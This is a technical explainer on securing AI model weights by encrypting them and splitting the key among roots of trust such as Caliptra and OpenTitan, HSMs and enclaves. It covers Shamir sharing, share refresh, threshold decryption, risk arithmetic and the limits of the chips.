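# Roots of trust and computing enclaves as holders of AI model key shares

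## Model weights, their keys and the chips that might hold them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. A developer can encrypt the stored weights and then concentrate on guarding the key. The developer can split the key into pieces and give each piece to a different device, so that a thief has to defeat more than one. Roots of trust, the small security circuits that check what software a computer starts with, could hold these pieces. Caliptra and OpenTitan are two open-source designs. The alternatives are hardware security modules, which governments and regulated industries use to store their keys, and enclaves, which are protected areas of a general-purpose processor.

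### The weight key

A program encrypts the weight file with an ordinary symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same secret number to encrypt and decrypt. This number, the weight key, is typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long. The stored file is useless without it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an encrypted model as inert until it reaches a machine that has proved what it is running. The research organization RAND includes hardware-based encryption of stored weights in its list of controls, and the guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends keeping the keys in a hardware security module and decrypting on demand.

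After encryption, the secrecy of the whole file depends on the 32-byte key. Developers can keep the encrypted file in backups and caches and let storage staff handle it, so they have to assume that an attacker can get a copy and would then need only the key. The key is also far easier to steal than the file. Sending one terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, and someone may notice the traffic, whereas 32 bytes fit on a line of text. Changing the key afterward does not undo the theft, because the old key still decrypts the old copy.

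### Who might steal it

*Titanium hardware security architecture* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of attacker on Google Cloud's servers, all of which also matter for model weights. One is an outsider, who usually begins by taking over an employee's or contractor's account and then moves from machine to machine. An outsider can also rent a virtual machine on the same hardware as the target and search for keys through side channels, which are leaks through things like timing.

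An insider administrator already has access to the computers. As Cohere's *Security Model* explains, the company that supplies the computers can normally read anything in their memory. An administrator can also deliberately install old firmware (the low-level software built into a device) that has a known security flaw, and then exploit that flaw.

Google Cloud lists several attacks open to someone with physical access: stealing a drive, tapping a network cable, plugging a hardware debugger into the motherboard, or freezing a memory module and reading it elsewhere. Encrypting the weights protects them if a drive is stolen but not if a memory module is, because an ordinary server running a model holds the decrypted weights in memory and, at least for a while, the key as well. A compromised manufacturer can also install malicious firmware before the hardware is delivered.

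These attackers differ widely in resources. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out a scale of security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the top level, Security Level 5, as one that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable state institutions. Weaker groups are catching up, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to help them.

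### The devices and the terms

A root of trust is a small security circuit that measures firmware, holds device secrets and signs statements about the device's state. It measures firmware by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of it before it runs. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains that the circuit is separate because the code running on a computer can't be used to verify that it is the intended code. In a Chromebook, the checking starts with the OpenTitan chip.

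Attestation is a signed statement about a device's identity and the code it has loaded. Caliptra, for example, collects the fingerprints of the firmware its host chip has loaded and signs them with a key unique to that chip. The verifier is the party or program that checks this evidence against a policy before anyone relies on it. Cohere, a company that sells language models, uses Intel's attestation service as its verifier. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the service confirms that the evidence is genuine and that the machine's encryption key belongs with it. The second check matters for key release because it lets a sender encrypt a secret so that only the machine that passed can open it.

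A hardware security module, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally under a set policy. It is usually a plug-in card or a box in a rack, and servers send it requests over the network. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* describes a newer kind, a chip in each new Azure server that generates, stores and uses keys without placing them in the server's memory.

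An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment that runs ordinary programs on a general processor or accelerator. The most important kind for large models is the confidential virtual machine, in which the processor encrypts the whole virtual machine's memory and shuts out the hypervisor, the software a cloud operator uses to run its customers' machines. Enclaves for AI no longer depend on GPUs alone. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 on Google's first confidential version of its TPU, the company's own AI chip.

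A key share is one of several pieces of a secret key, and a share holder is a device that stores one share and controls when it is released or used. The threshold is the number of shares needed to use the key, written t-of-n, where n is the total number of shares. With a 2-of-3 threshold, a thief needs the shares from two holders to open the encrypted weights file, and the developer can still open it after losing one holder.

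### Caliptra

Caliptra is a circuit design that chip companies build into larger chips, such as server processors, GPUs and the controllers of solid-state drives. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, which joined the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation, in December 2022 (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Anyone may contribute to the design or build it into a chip, but a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025).

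The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024) gives the block's size as about a quarter of a square millimeter. The block starts in under 200 milliseconds, establishes the chip's identity, and then waits for requests from the rest of the chip. Its threat model covers an attacker who has the chip on a bench and can probe its pins or disturb its power supply, but not one who opens the package and strips the chip layer by layer. Under the specification, chip companies are expected to use the circuit and firmware without modification. An outside review of the common design therefore helps check every chip that uses it, but a flaw in the design would also appear in every chip with that version.

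The partners released the design of version 2.1 in October 2025, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), and work on version 2.2 was under way in 2026. The program for an October conference lists talks on the new version's testing and its USB connection, and the conference's speakers include employees of Intel, Marvell and the four founders (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

It is harder to establish how many shipping chips contain Caliptra. The specification records commitments by Google and Microsoft for their own cloud chips and by AMD for its server products. Google Cloud describes Caliptra as a working part of its server architecture, and Axiado, which makes control chips for servers, offers version 1.0 as an option. In *CHIPS Alliance 2025*, Mains (2026), the organization's director, reported "widespread adoption" in cloud, memory and storage chips but named no products. Adoption is evidently real,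 but a developer who wants to know whether a particular GPU or drive contains Caliptra will still have to ask its maker.

### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is a design for a complete root of trust, which a manufacturer can produce as a separate chip, called Earl Grey, or build into a larger chip, in a version called Darjeeling. Google started the project in 2018 with lowRISC, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge, England, and the partners announced it in November 2019. LowRISC still looks after it. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton began producing Earl Grey in February 2025, and the chipmaker Rivos announced a root of trust based on Darjeeling that October.

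A separate root-of-trust chip connects to the processor through wires on the circuit board, and Google Cloud warns that an attacker with physical access can bypass the chip by tampering with those wires. A circuit inside the processor's own package is harder to reach. If a separate chip holds a key share, the danger is manageable as long as the share is encrypted for its destination before it leaves the chip, so that the wires carry nothing readable.

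Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that its first use in Google's data centers would come "later this year". The public record does not show that this has happened. Early in 2026, a promotional list on lowRISC's website claimed that the chip was in production for data centers as well as Chromebooks, but in March Google, which would install the chips, still described the data-center work as unfinished. In July, lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) mentioned only Chromebooks as a product in which Earl Grey ships. In late November, lowRISC's *Newsroom* had no headline about a data-center deployment. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, an undated account by Fraunhofer AISEC, the German institute that tested the chip, says it will go into Google's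 data centers "soon".

Google may have begun the deployment without announcing it, but as of late November 2026 it is best treated as planned and unconfirmed. OpenTitan may be confused with Titan, a separate root-of-trust chip that Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes as already in use in the company's servers. Google Cloud's architecture page connects the two, but its text dates from September 2024, before Nuvoton began making production chips. A successor, Earl Grey 2, is still being designed, and lowRISC expects that work to continue into the first half of 2027.

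### Storing a secret, using it, and computing on what it unlocks

Claims about secure hardware often conflate three jobs that need very different machines. The first is storing a secret where outsiders cannot read it. The second is using a secret inside a boundary and releasing only the result, as when a root of trust signs an attestation and sends out the signature but keeps the signing key inside. The third is computing on what the secret unlocks, which for a model means repeatedly multiplying the decrypted weights with users' inputs at GPU speed.

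A root of trust does the first two but is too small for the third. Caliptra, for example, has 521 kilobytes of memory for firmware, about one two-millionth of a terabyte (Kelly, 2025, *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*). An HSM has more memory and is faster, but it is also built for keys and cannot run a large model. An enclave can do all three, although researchers have broken into enclaves too.

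Confusing the second job with the third makes the weights seem safer than they are. Microsoft claims that keys in its server HSM never appear in the server's memory, but this claim covers only the keys. Even if such a module decrypted an entire weight file by itself and never released the weight key, the decrypted weights would still have to go to the GPUs. A thief who could read them there would have the model and would not need the key.

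The difference between the first two jobs also matters for key shares. A holder that only stores its share has to release it for use, and the share is then only as safe as the machine that receives it. A holder that can compute with its share can keep it and send out a partial decryption, which is a result computed from the share. Whether a chip can do this depends on which operations its designers built in.

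### A model with three share holders

Suppose a developer has a model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each in a one-terabyte file. The developer encrypts the file under a 256-bit weight key, puts it in ordinary cloud storage and splits the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. One share goes to an OpenTitan chip on a server's motherboard, another to a Caliptra block inside a processor in a different server, and the third to an HSM in a rack. The recipient, which will run the model, is a confidential virtual machine with several GPUs attached. Each part of this hypothetical arrangement raises a question about what the real device can do.

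When the recipient starts, it produces an attestation of its hardware and software. A verifier checks this evidence on behalf of each share holder, and any two holders that accept the result send their shares, encrypted so that only this recipient can open them. The recipient then combines the two shares, a step called reconstruction, and the whole weight key exists in one place for the first time since it was split. The recipient uses the key to decrypt the terabyte of weights and loads them into the GPUs.

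Apart from splitting the key among three holders, the example follows a pattern that vendors already document. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a single key-release service that gives the model key to a confidential virtual machine after attestation has passed. The host's operator can run the service without being able to read the model. Anyone who takes over the key-release service, or writes its policy, can release the key. Splitting the key removes this single point of failure, provided that the three holders are not compromised together.

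The three share holders are less independent than their names suggest. A common failure is a single flaw, or the loss of one supplier or signing key, that defeats several holders at once. Google helped found both OpenTitan and Caliptra, and it reports that Caliptra is adapting circuit designs first made for OpenTitan. A mistake in a reused part could therefore affect both holders, and two shares are enough to meet a 2-of-3 threshold. The HSM offers more independence if the developer considers these ties when choosing its maker. Microsoft, for example, builds its own HSM and also helped found Caliptra.

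## What splitting a key guarantees, and when the guarantee ends

A thief who steals one share from a 2-of-3 set learns nothing about the weight key, even with unlimited computing power. This guarantee is a mathematical theorem, but it protects the key only while the shares stay apart. Once a recipient combines two of them, the key is only as safe as the machine where they were combined. The theorem also doesn't cover how hard it is to steal a second share after the first, which depends on the devices that hold the shares and what those devices have in common.

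### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

To split a secret with a threshold of two, the developer takes a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret's value, gives it a random slope, and hands each holder one point on it. Any two holders can work out the line and read off where it crosses the axis. For a higher threshold t, the developer uses a curve that takes t points to determine, namely a polynomial of degree t − 1:

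f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

Here s is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and holder number i receives f(i).

The arithmetic is modular, so it keeps only the remainder of each result after division by a fixed prime. With the prime 17, the secret 11 and the random slope 5, the function is f(x) = 11 + 5x. Holder 1 receives 16, holder 2 receives 4 (the remainder of 21), and holder 3 receives 9 (the remainder of 26).

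Holders 1 and 3 can recover the secret by Lagrange interpolation, which multiplies each share by a fixed number and adds the results. For these two holders, the multipliers are 10 and 8. The sum is 10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17, so the secret is 11. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, so anyone can calculate them without knowing the secret.

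Holder 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 16. If the secret is 0, the slope is 16, and if the secret is 1, the slope is 15. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the developer chose the slope uniformly at random, so the share doesn't make any secret more or less likely than it was before. The same is true of any t − 1 shares, no matter how much computing power is available, because for each possible secret, exactly one polynomial passes through it and the known points.

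This proof depends on details that a careless programmer could get wrong. With ordinary whole numbers and no negative slopes, a holder whose share was 3 would know that the secret was at most 3. A program that never chose a slope of zero would reveal to each holder that the secret differs from its share. A thief who can predict the slope needs only one share to find the secret, since 16 − 5 is 11. The developer therefore needs a good random-number generator on the machine that does the splitting.

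A real weight key has 256 bits, so the developer uses a much larger prime or splits the key into blocks, as Shamir suggests for long secrets. Each share is as long as the key, which is 32 bytes. One reason to encrypt the model and split only the key is that each Shamir share of the one-terabyte file would also be a terabyte.

Cutting the key into pieces would be much weaker than Shamir splitting. If four holders each had a quarter of a 256-bit key, a thief with three of the quarters would have only 64 bits left to guess, which a well-funded attacker could do. With a 4-of-4 Shamir split, a thief with three shares would still have to guess all 256 bits.

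### Requiring every share

If the developer wants every holder to have a veto, a simpler method is to split the key using exclusive or (XOR), an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a three-way version in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (2019). The developer picks two random strings as the first two shares and XORs both with the key to make the third. If the key is 1011 and the random shares are 0110 and 1100, the third share is 0001. XORing all three shares recovers the key, while any two of them are random bits.

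XOR needs no prime numbers or multiplication, so it is easy to build and check. But losing any one share makes the key unrecoverable, and one broken or hostile holder can block everyone else. NIST recommends stating a separate threshold for each property. For example, the three-way XOR split keeps the key secret after two thefts but can't survive a single loss, whereas a 2-of-3 Shamir split tolerates one theft and one loss. For a threshold of t shares, Shamir recommends n = 2t − 1 holders, which tolerates t − 1 thefts and t − 1 losses.

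A developer could also build a 2-of-3 split from XOR by splitting the key separately for each pair of holders. This soon becomes unwieldy as the number of holders grows. The eleven scientists would need 462 splits, and each would store 252 strings, the same figures as for the padlocks.

HSM makers are already familiar with key splitting. NIST notes that FIPS 140-2, then the US standard for cryptographic modules, required at its two highest levels that all but one of a key's components together reveal nothing about the key except its length. But the rule covered only the splitting, so a device could meet it and still reassemble the whole key every time it was needed.

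### Checking the shares

Shamir's basic scheme doesn't detect wrong shares. If holder 3 sends 10 instead of 9, the calculation returns 2 instead of 11. The recipient will notice when the key fails to open the file, but can't tell which holder sent a wrong share or whether the developer gave out bad shares.

Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check its share without seeing the others. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) uses a version by the cryptographer Paul Feldman. The developer disguises each coefficient by raising a fixed number to the power of that coefficient, modulo a second, larger prime, and publishes the result.

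In the worked example, the second prime can be 103 and the fixed number 64, whose powers repeat every 17 steps. All the arithmetic here is modulo 103. The developer publishes 64¹¹ = 14 and 64⁵ = 93. Holder 3 raises 64 to the power of its share, 9, and gets 8. It also calculates 14 × 93³ from the published numbers and gets 8. The results match, so its share is correct. A false share of 10 would have given 100 in the first calculation.

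The check weakens the secrecy guarantee. With numbers this small, anyone can find the secret by trying all 17 powers. With primes hundreds of digits long, no known method could find it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, but a large quantum computer could. A variant by Torben Pedersen keeps the shares secret even against unlimited computing power, and Herzberg and colleagues note that their method works with either version of the check.

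### Refreshing the shares

A stolen share stays useful for as long as the secret does, so a thief who copies one share this year can wait for someone to discover a flaw in another holder. Herzberg and colleagues proposed that the holders regularly replace their shares without changing the secret. If a secret has to last five years, refreshing the shares weekly cuts the time the thief has to break into enough holders from five years to one week.

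The holders do this by adding a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0. In the example, adding 7x turns 11 + 5x into 11 + 12x. Holder 1 adds 7 to its share, holder 2 adds 14 and holder 3 adds 21, so the new shares are 6, 1 and 13. Any two of them still give 11. Old shares don't work with new ones. A thief who combines holder 1's old share, 16, with holder 3's new one, 13, gets 9 instead of 11.

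So that no single holder knows the whole update, each holder generates a random polynomial and sends every other holder the value meant for it. Each holder then adds up the values it receives. A polynomial that is not zero at x = 0 would change the secret, and Feldman's check detects any holder that uses one.

Refresh fails if the holders don't erase their old shares. Suppose a thief copied 16 from holder 1 before the refresh and breaks into holder 3 afterward. If holder 3 has kept only its new share, the thief learns nothing about the secret. But if holder 3's old share, 9, survives in a backup, the thief can combine it with 16 and recover the secret, 11. Holder 3 must also erase the update, 21, because subtracting it from the new share gives the old one. So the protocol requires each holder to erase everything except its current share.

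The protocol also works only if an attacker controls fewer than half the holders in any one period. A holder that an attacker controls during a refresh counts toward that limit in the periods before and after it. The holders need synchronized clocks and a channel on which all of them receive every message.

Later work found problems with refresh when security must hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007), in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, presented two types of attack on refresh by adding zero and proved conditions under which it is secure. They also concluded that neither this method nor an alternative, in which the holders share out their shares again, is secure against an attacker who moves from holder to holder. Refresh is meant to stop such attackers, so a developer should ask for a security proof of the exact protocol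 rather than accept a supplier's assurance that it refreshes shares.

Refreshing the shares can also retire a holder, since the others can move to new shares and leave it with a useless one. A refresh doesn't stop a thief who already has the weight key, because the key stays the same.

### Threshold decryption

So far, the holders have sent their shares to the recipient. With threshold decryption, they keep their shares and send only partial decryptions. The developer splits a separate long-term secret, s, and wraps the weight key (encrypts it for storage) with the matching public key.

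The calculation uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point G to itself s times gives the point sG. A computer can do this quickly even when s has 256 bits, but no known method on an ordinary computer can recover s from G and sG in a reasonable time. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Setup.** Each holder i gets a Shamir share sᵢ of the secret s, and everyone can see the public key sG.
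2. **Wrapping.** The developer picks a random number r and calculates the point R = rG. Multiplying the public key by r gives r(sG), which is the same point as sR. The developer turns this point into an encryption key, encrypts the weight key with it, stores the result alongside R, and erases r.
3. **Partial decryption.** The recipient sends R to the holders together with its attestation. Each holder that accepts the evidence returns sᵢR.
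4. **Combination.** The recipient multiplies the answers by the Lagrange multipliers and adds them. The sum is sR, from which it derives the same encryption key and unwraps the weight key.

The earlier example illustrates the last step. On a toy curve with 17 points and s = 11, holder 1 returns 16R and holder 3 returns 9R. The recipient calculates 10 × 16R + 8 × 9R = 232R. Since 17R is zero on this curve, 232R is the same point as 11R, or sR. The recipient gets sR without ever having s, and on a full-sized curve it couldn't work out holder 1's share from the point holder 1 returns.

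NIST explains that the holders can generate their shares jointly, so the long-term secret doesn't have to exist in one place even at the start. The weight key can't have the same protection in this arrangement, because it exists in full on the machine that encrypts the model and on every recipient that decrypts it.

A faulty partial decryption spoils the result just as a faulty share does. In *Performance and Security of TEE-Based Threshold Cryptography* (Haller, Leinweber and colleagues, 2026), each holder is an enclave that signs its partial decryption to show that it used the right share. If a broken enclave signs a false one, the recipient tries different combinations of partial decryptions until one works. With 2-of-3 there are only three pairs to try, but the number of combinations grows quickly for larger groups.

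Haller and colleagues compare this with a design in which every enclave has the whole secret key and uses it only after enough parties have approved. Both designs require several approvals, but one broken enclave exposes the entire key in the whole-key design and only a single share in the split-key design. A supplier that advertises "two-party approval" may be offering either, so a developer needs to ask whether each enclave holds the whole key or only a share.

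NIST has not yet settled on a standard for threshold decryption. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites proposals for a range of operations, including the elliptic-curve multiplication used here. According to NIST, the third round of preview talks ran from September 30 to October 13, 2026. The call also covers the encryption method inside ML-KEM, the agency's quantum-resistant standard for exchanging keys. This matters for long-lived models because an attacker could copy a key wrapped with elliptic-curve encryption today and unwrap it with a future quantum computer, a weakness that Shamir shares don't have.

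### What fresh consent controls

A recipient with enough raw shares can rebuild the secret at any time. Oxide's *Trust Quorum and Rack Unlock* describes such a design for server racks, in which each server collects shares from the others, rebuilds the rack's secret, unlocks its drives and then erases the secret. The servers that sent shares have to trust the recipient to erase it.

With threshold decryption, the share holders must consent to each unwrapping. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with its own weight key, and wraps all ten keys to the same public key. A recipient with two raw shares of s could open all ten, whereas a recipient with two partial decryptions for the first version can open only that one and must ask again for the next. The holders can refuse, for example because the recipient's firmware is now out of date. They can also limit how many requests they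 answer and log each one.

This control works only if a holder can identify what it is unwrapping. If a holder multiplies any point it receives, an attacker can hide R by adding a known multiple of G, then remove the effect of that addition from the answer. The holder's record would show a request for an unknown point, not for the model that the attacker opened. Secure schemes are therefore designed to withstand attackers who can submit ciphertexts of their choosing, and a holder should check that each request belongs to a file it recognizes. Holders also have to encrypt their answers to the recipient, because an eavesdropper who collected two answers could otherwise unwrap the weight key from the stored copy.

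Requiring fresh consent doesn't revoke access already granted, because a recipient that has unwrapped a weight key once can keep it and open the same file again without asking. It can also copy the decrypted weights. If the developer no longer trusts a recipient, refusing further requests protects only the models that the recipient has not yet opened.

Shamir's example shows why this is a greater problem for AI models. He imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine accepts cards from any three executives, builds a temporary signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine contains no secret between cheques, so nobody has to guard it then. A server running a model can erase the weight key after loading the model, but it needs the decrypted weights for as long as it answers users.

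In principle, the holders could decrypt the file jointly, so that even the weight key never appeared on the recipient. Brandão and Peralta's call includes this kind of split AES decryption. But a one-terabyte file contains 62.5 billion AES blocks, and NIST warns that threshold versions of some such ciphers need far more computation than ordinary versions. The recipient would also still end up with the decrypted weights.

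### Illustrative risks

Some simple arithmetic shows how much splitting the key can help. Suppose that each holder has a 0.05 probability of being broken in a given year, independently of the others. This figure is illustrative and not an estimate for any real device. A 2-of-3 set fails if exactly two holders are broken or if all three are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

This is about one-seventh of the risk from a single holder. But the thief can also attack the recipient, where one break-in is enough. If there is one recipient, with the same 0.05 risk, the total probability of theft is 1 − 0.99275 × 0.95, or about 0.057. With twenty independent recipients, it is 1 − 0.99275 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

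The table compares several ways of storing the key. The lockout column is based on the assumption that each holder also has a 0.05 chance of permanently losing its share.

| Arrangement | Theft from holders | Lockout | Theft, with one recipient | Theft, with twenty recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.66 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.050 | 0.64 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.00725 | 0.00725 | 0.057 | 0.64 |
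| 3-of-5 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.051 | 0.64 |

With one recipient, moving from a single key holder to a 2-of-3 split cuts the risk of theft by about 40 percent. With twenty recipients, neither that change nor adding more holders makes much difference to the total risk. A developer with that many recipients would gain more from using fewer of them or making each one harder to break into. Splitting still protects copies of the encrypted file in backups and storage, as well as models that no recipient has opened yet.

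Under the same assumptions, if the holders never refresh their shares, the chance that a given holder is broken within five years is about 0.23, and the chance that a thief collects two shares is about 0.13. If the holders refresh every year, erase their old shares and remove any intruders, the thief has to break two holders in the same year, and the five-year risk falls to about 0.036. NIST warns that a threshold system without renewal can eventually become less secure than a single device. In this example, that happens in the fourteenth year, when each holder's chance of having been broken passes one-half.

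### Common failure

All of these figures assume that the holders have no common failure. NIST gives the example of a bug in an operating system that every holder runs. Once someone has found the bug, breaking into all the holders may be no harder than breaking into one.

If there is also a 0.02 chance of a failure that opens every holder, on top of their separate risks, the probability of theft from the 2-of-3 set rises from 0.00725 to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99275, or about 0.027. Moving to 3-of-5 reduces it only to about 0.021, and adding more similar holders can't bring it below 0.02. Replacing one of the three holders with a different kind of device would help more, but only if the other two don't share a flaw, since any two shares are enough to reconstruct the key.

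Variety makes the group of holders safer but the group of recipients less safe, because a thief needs only one recipient. If twenty recipients have separate weaknesses and each has a 0.05 chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is 0.64. If the twenty were identical and a single flaw opened either all or none of them, that chance would be 0.05.

Holders can also have a weakness in common outside their own hardware. NIST's list of things a group may have in common includes physical location, passwords, access control and certificate authorities. The verifier may matter most for key release. Three holders from three manufacturers offer little protection if they all rely on one verifier and a thief can make it approve a false recipient, because each holder would give the thief its share even while working correctly.

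Placing several holders on one chip is riskier still, because NIST advises designers to assume that an attacker who can measure the chip will learn something about each of them. A Caliptra block on the same chip as the enclave that runs the model may therefore not count as a separate holder. Both depend on one vendor's design, factory and signing keys, so one failure could expose the key share and the decrypted weights together.

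## What Caliptra and OpenTitan can store and compute

A share holder has to keep its share through a power cut, destroy the old share after a refresh, and, for threshold decryption, compute with the share and output only the result. It should also count the requests it answers. The published designs of Caliptra and OpenTitan show which of these tasks the hardware allows. The designs are evidence of what a manufacturer could build, but they don't establish what any chip on sale does today.

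### Caliptra's processor, mailbox and engines

Caliptra contains a small 32-bit processor and a set of cryptographic engines, which are circuits that each perform one kind of calculation. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, the processor has 256 KiB of memory for instructions and another 256 KiB for data. The published timings assume a clock speed of 400 MHz.

The rest of the chip communicates with Caliptra through a mailbox, a shared memory buffer. A sender claims the mailbox by reading a lock register. It then writes a command number, the length of its message and the message, and sets a bit that interrupts Caliptra's processor. The firmware reads the command, puts any answer in the same buffer and changes a status register. The sender reads the answer and releases the lock. The hardware checks which component is using the mailbox, but only the firmware interprets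 the messages.

The mailbox was originally 256 KiB. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists a cut to 16 KiB in version 2.1 for chips in which Caliptra manages the whole startup process. Either size is ample for a 32-byte share. A more serious constraint is that the mailbox connects only to the surrounding chip, so a request from a remote recipient would have to pass through other firmware, which could drop, delay or repeat it.

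Caliptra has engines for hashing, AES, HMAC (which uses a secret key to authenticate a message) and P-384, a standard elliptic curve. Version 2.0 added hardware for elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman (ECDH), which multiplies a point on the curve by a secret number, the same calculation that a partial decryption needs. Version 2.1 added ML-KEM. The specification gives no timing for ECDH, but generating a P-384 key consists mostly of one such multiplication and takes 2.3 milliseconds, so Caliptra could probably compute about 400 partial decryptions per second, far more than a share holder would need.

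### From a fused secret to the runtime key

Caliptra's identity begins with a 512-bit random number that the manufacturer burns into fuses, which are memory cells that can change only once. The main specification from CHIPS Alliance describes how each start of the chip turns this number into a chain of keys:

1. The hardware unscrambles the fused number with a key built into the circuit and puts the resulting device secret in the key vault.
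2. Permanent startup code derives the first identity key, IDevID, from the device secret, which the hardware then erases. The manufacturer signs a certificate for this key during production.
3. The startup code derives a second key, LDevID, by mixing in up to 32 bytes that the chip's owner can burn into other fuses.
4. It derives a third key, AliasFMC, by mixing in the fingerprint of the first piece of loadable firmware and the chip's security settings, such as whether debugging is on.
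5. That firmware derives the runtime key, AliasRT, by mixing in the fingerprint of the main firmware, which answers the mailbox.

Each key signs a certificate for the next one, so a verifier can follow the chain from the manufacturer's signature to the running firmware. If someone loads different firmware, the chip derives a different runtime key, and the certificate for that key includes the new firmware's fingerprint.

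This is useful for attestation but awkward for storing a share. If the firmware encrypts its share with a key derived from the runtime stage, it can't read the share after a routine update, because the new firmware can't derive the old key. CHIPS Alliance notes that one firmware image has no access to another's secret, and that Caliptra "does not seal secrets directly". Instead, Caliptra can help an external security chip determine when to release a secret. To keep a share readable across updates, a developer would need a wrapping key derived before the main firmware's fingerprint enters the chain.

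The owner's fuses protect against a thief who copied the manufacturer's secret before delivery, because the thief could calculate IDevID but not an LDevID that includes the owner's random bytes. An owner should therefore burn these fuses and record the new LDevID before sending the chip a share. CHIPS Alliance also warns that with version 1.0, an attacker in the supply chain could submit its own key for the manufacturer to certify. A developer might then encrypt a share to the attacker's key, believing the key belonged to a genuine chip. Version 2.0 protects certificate requests against tampering.

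### The key vault

The key vault has 24 slots of 64 bytes each. Engines can use the keys, but the processor has no wires for reading them. Firmware refers to a key by its slot number. To run HMAC with the key in slot 8, for example, the firmware gives the engine that number. The hardware copies the key into the engine, blocks the firmware from reading the result and sends it to another slot.

Each slot also records which engines may use its key, and firmware can't change this list after the hardware has stored the key. Firmware can lock a slot until the next reset, and it can clear any slot it has not locked. The hardware empties the vault when the power goes off, and it wipes the secrets when someone turns on debugging.

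The vault protects keys even from Caliptra's own firmware. For Caliptra's most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes that the attacker controls all the replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's. A share outside the vault wouldn't have this protection. Version 2.0 added mailbox commands that let the rest of the chip store keys with Caliptra and use them. The firmware keeps these keys encrypted in its ordinary data memory, which protects them from other components, but an attacker who took over the firmware could presumably decrypt them.

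### OpenTitan's Earl Grey

Earl Grey is slower than Caliptra but more self-contained. It has a 32-bit processor with a nominal clock speed of 100 MHz, 128 KiB of main working memory and 1 MiB of flash. Flash keeps its contents without power, and firmware can erase and rewrite it, so Earl Grey can store a share inside the chip.

A circuit called the key manager derives keys from the chip's permanent secrets and from values that each stage of startup supplies. It can send a key to the engines without passing it through the processor's memory, much as Caliptra's vault does. Unlike the vault, the key manager only derives keys, so it can't take in a number that a developer has chosen, such as a Shamir share. To store a chosen share, the firmware would have to encrypt it with a key from the key manager and write the result to flash.

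Earl Grey also has a small second processor, OTBN, for arithmetic on 256-bit numbers. Developers can program it, whereas Caliptra's elliptic-curve engine offers a fixed set of operations. OpenTitan's software library supports ECDH on several curves, including P-384, as well as ML-KEM and a standard way of encrypting one key with another.

### Why the chips must hand over a key

A dense AI model uses every weight to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. A dense model with a trillion weights therefore needs at least a trillion multiplications per token. If Caliptra could do one multiplication in every clock cycle, each token would take:

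1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 400,000,000 = 2,500 seconds

Each token would take about 42 minutes, so a 500-token answer would take about two weeks. OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, running at 100 MHz, would take four times as long. A data-center GPU can do hundreds of trillions of multiplications per second.

Many large models are not dense and use only a fraction of their weights for each token. At 5 percent, Caliptra would still need about two minutes per token. The actual times would be longer, because these estimates exclude the time needed to fetch the weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each occupy two terabytes, so Caliptra would have to refill its data memory more than seven million times per token to run a dense model of that size.

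Decrypting the weights is easier than running the model, but it would still be slow. Caliptra's AES engine reuses an OpenTitan design. CHIPS Alliance reports that the engine takes 56 cycles to encrypt one 16-byte block with a 128-bit key. The one-terabyte file in the earlier example has 62.5 billion blocks, so at that rate the engine would need 3.5 trillion cycles.

The weight key in that example has 256 bits, and AES does 14 rounds of scrambling with a key of that length, compared with 10 for a 128-bit key. The hardware specification gives no timing for 256-bit keys, but scaling by the number of rounds suggests about 76 cycles per block. The table assumes that Earl Grey's engine takes the same number of cycles as Caliptra's.

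| Task | Caliptra at 400 MHz | Earl Grey at 100 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| One token from a dense trillion-weight model | 42 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Decrypting one terabyte, 128-bit key | 2.4 hours | 9.7 hours |
| Decrypting one terabyte, 256-bit key (estimate) | 3.3 hours | 13 hours |

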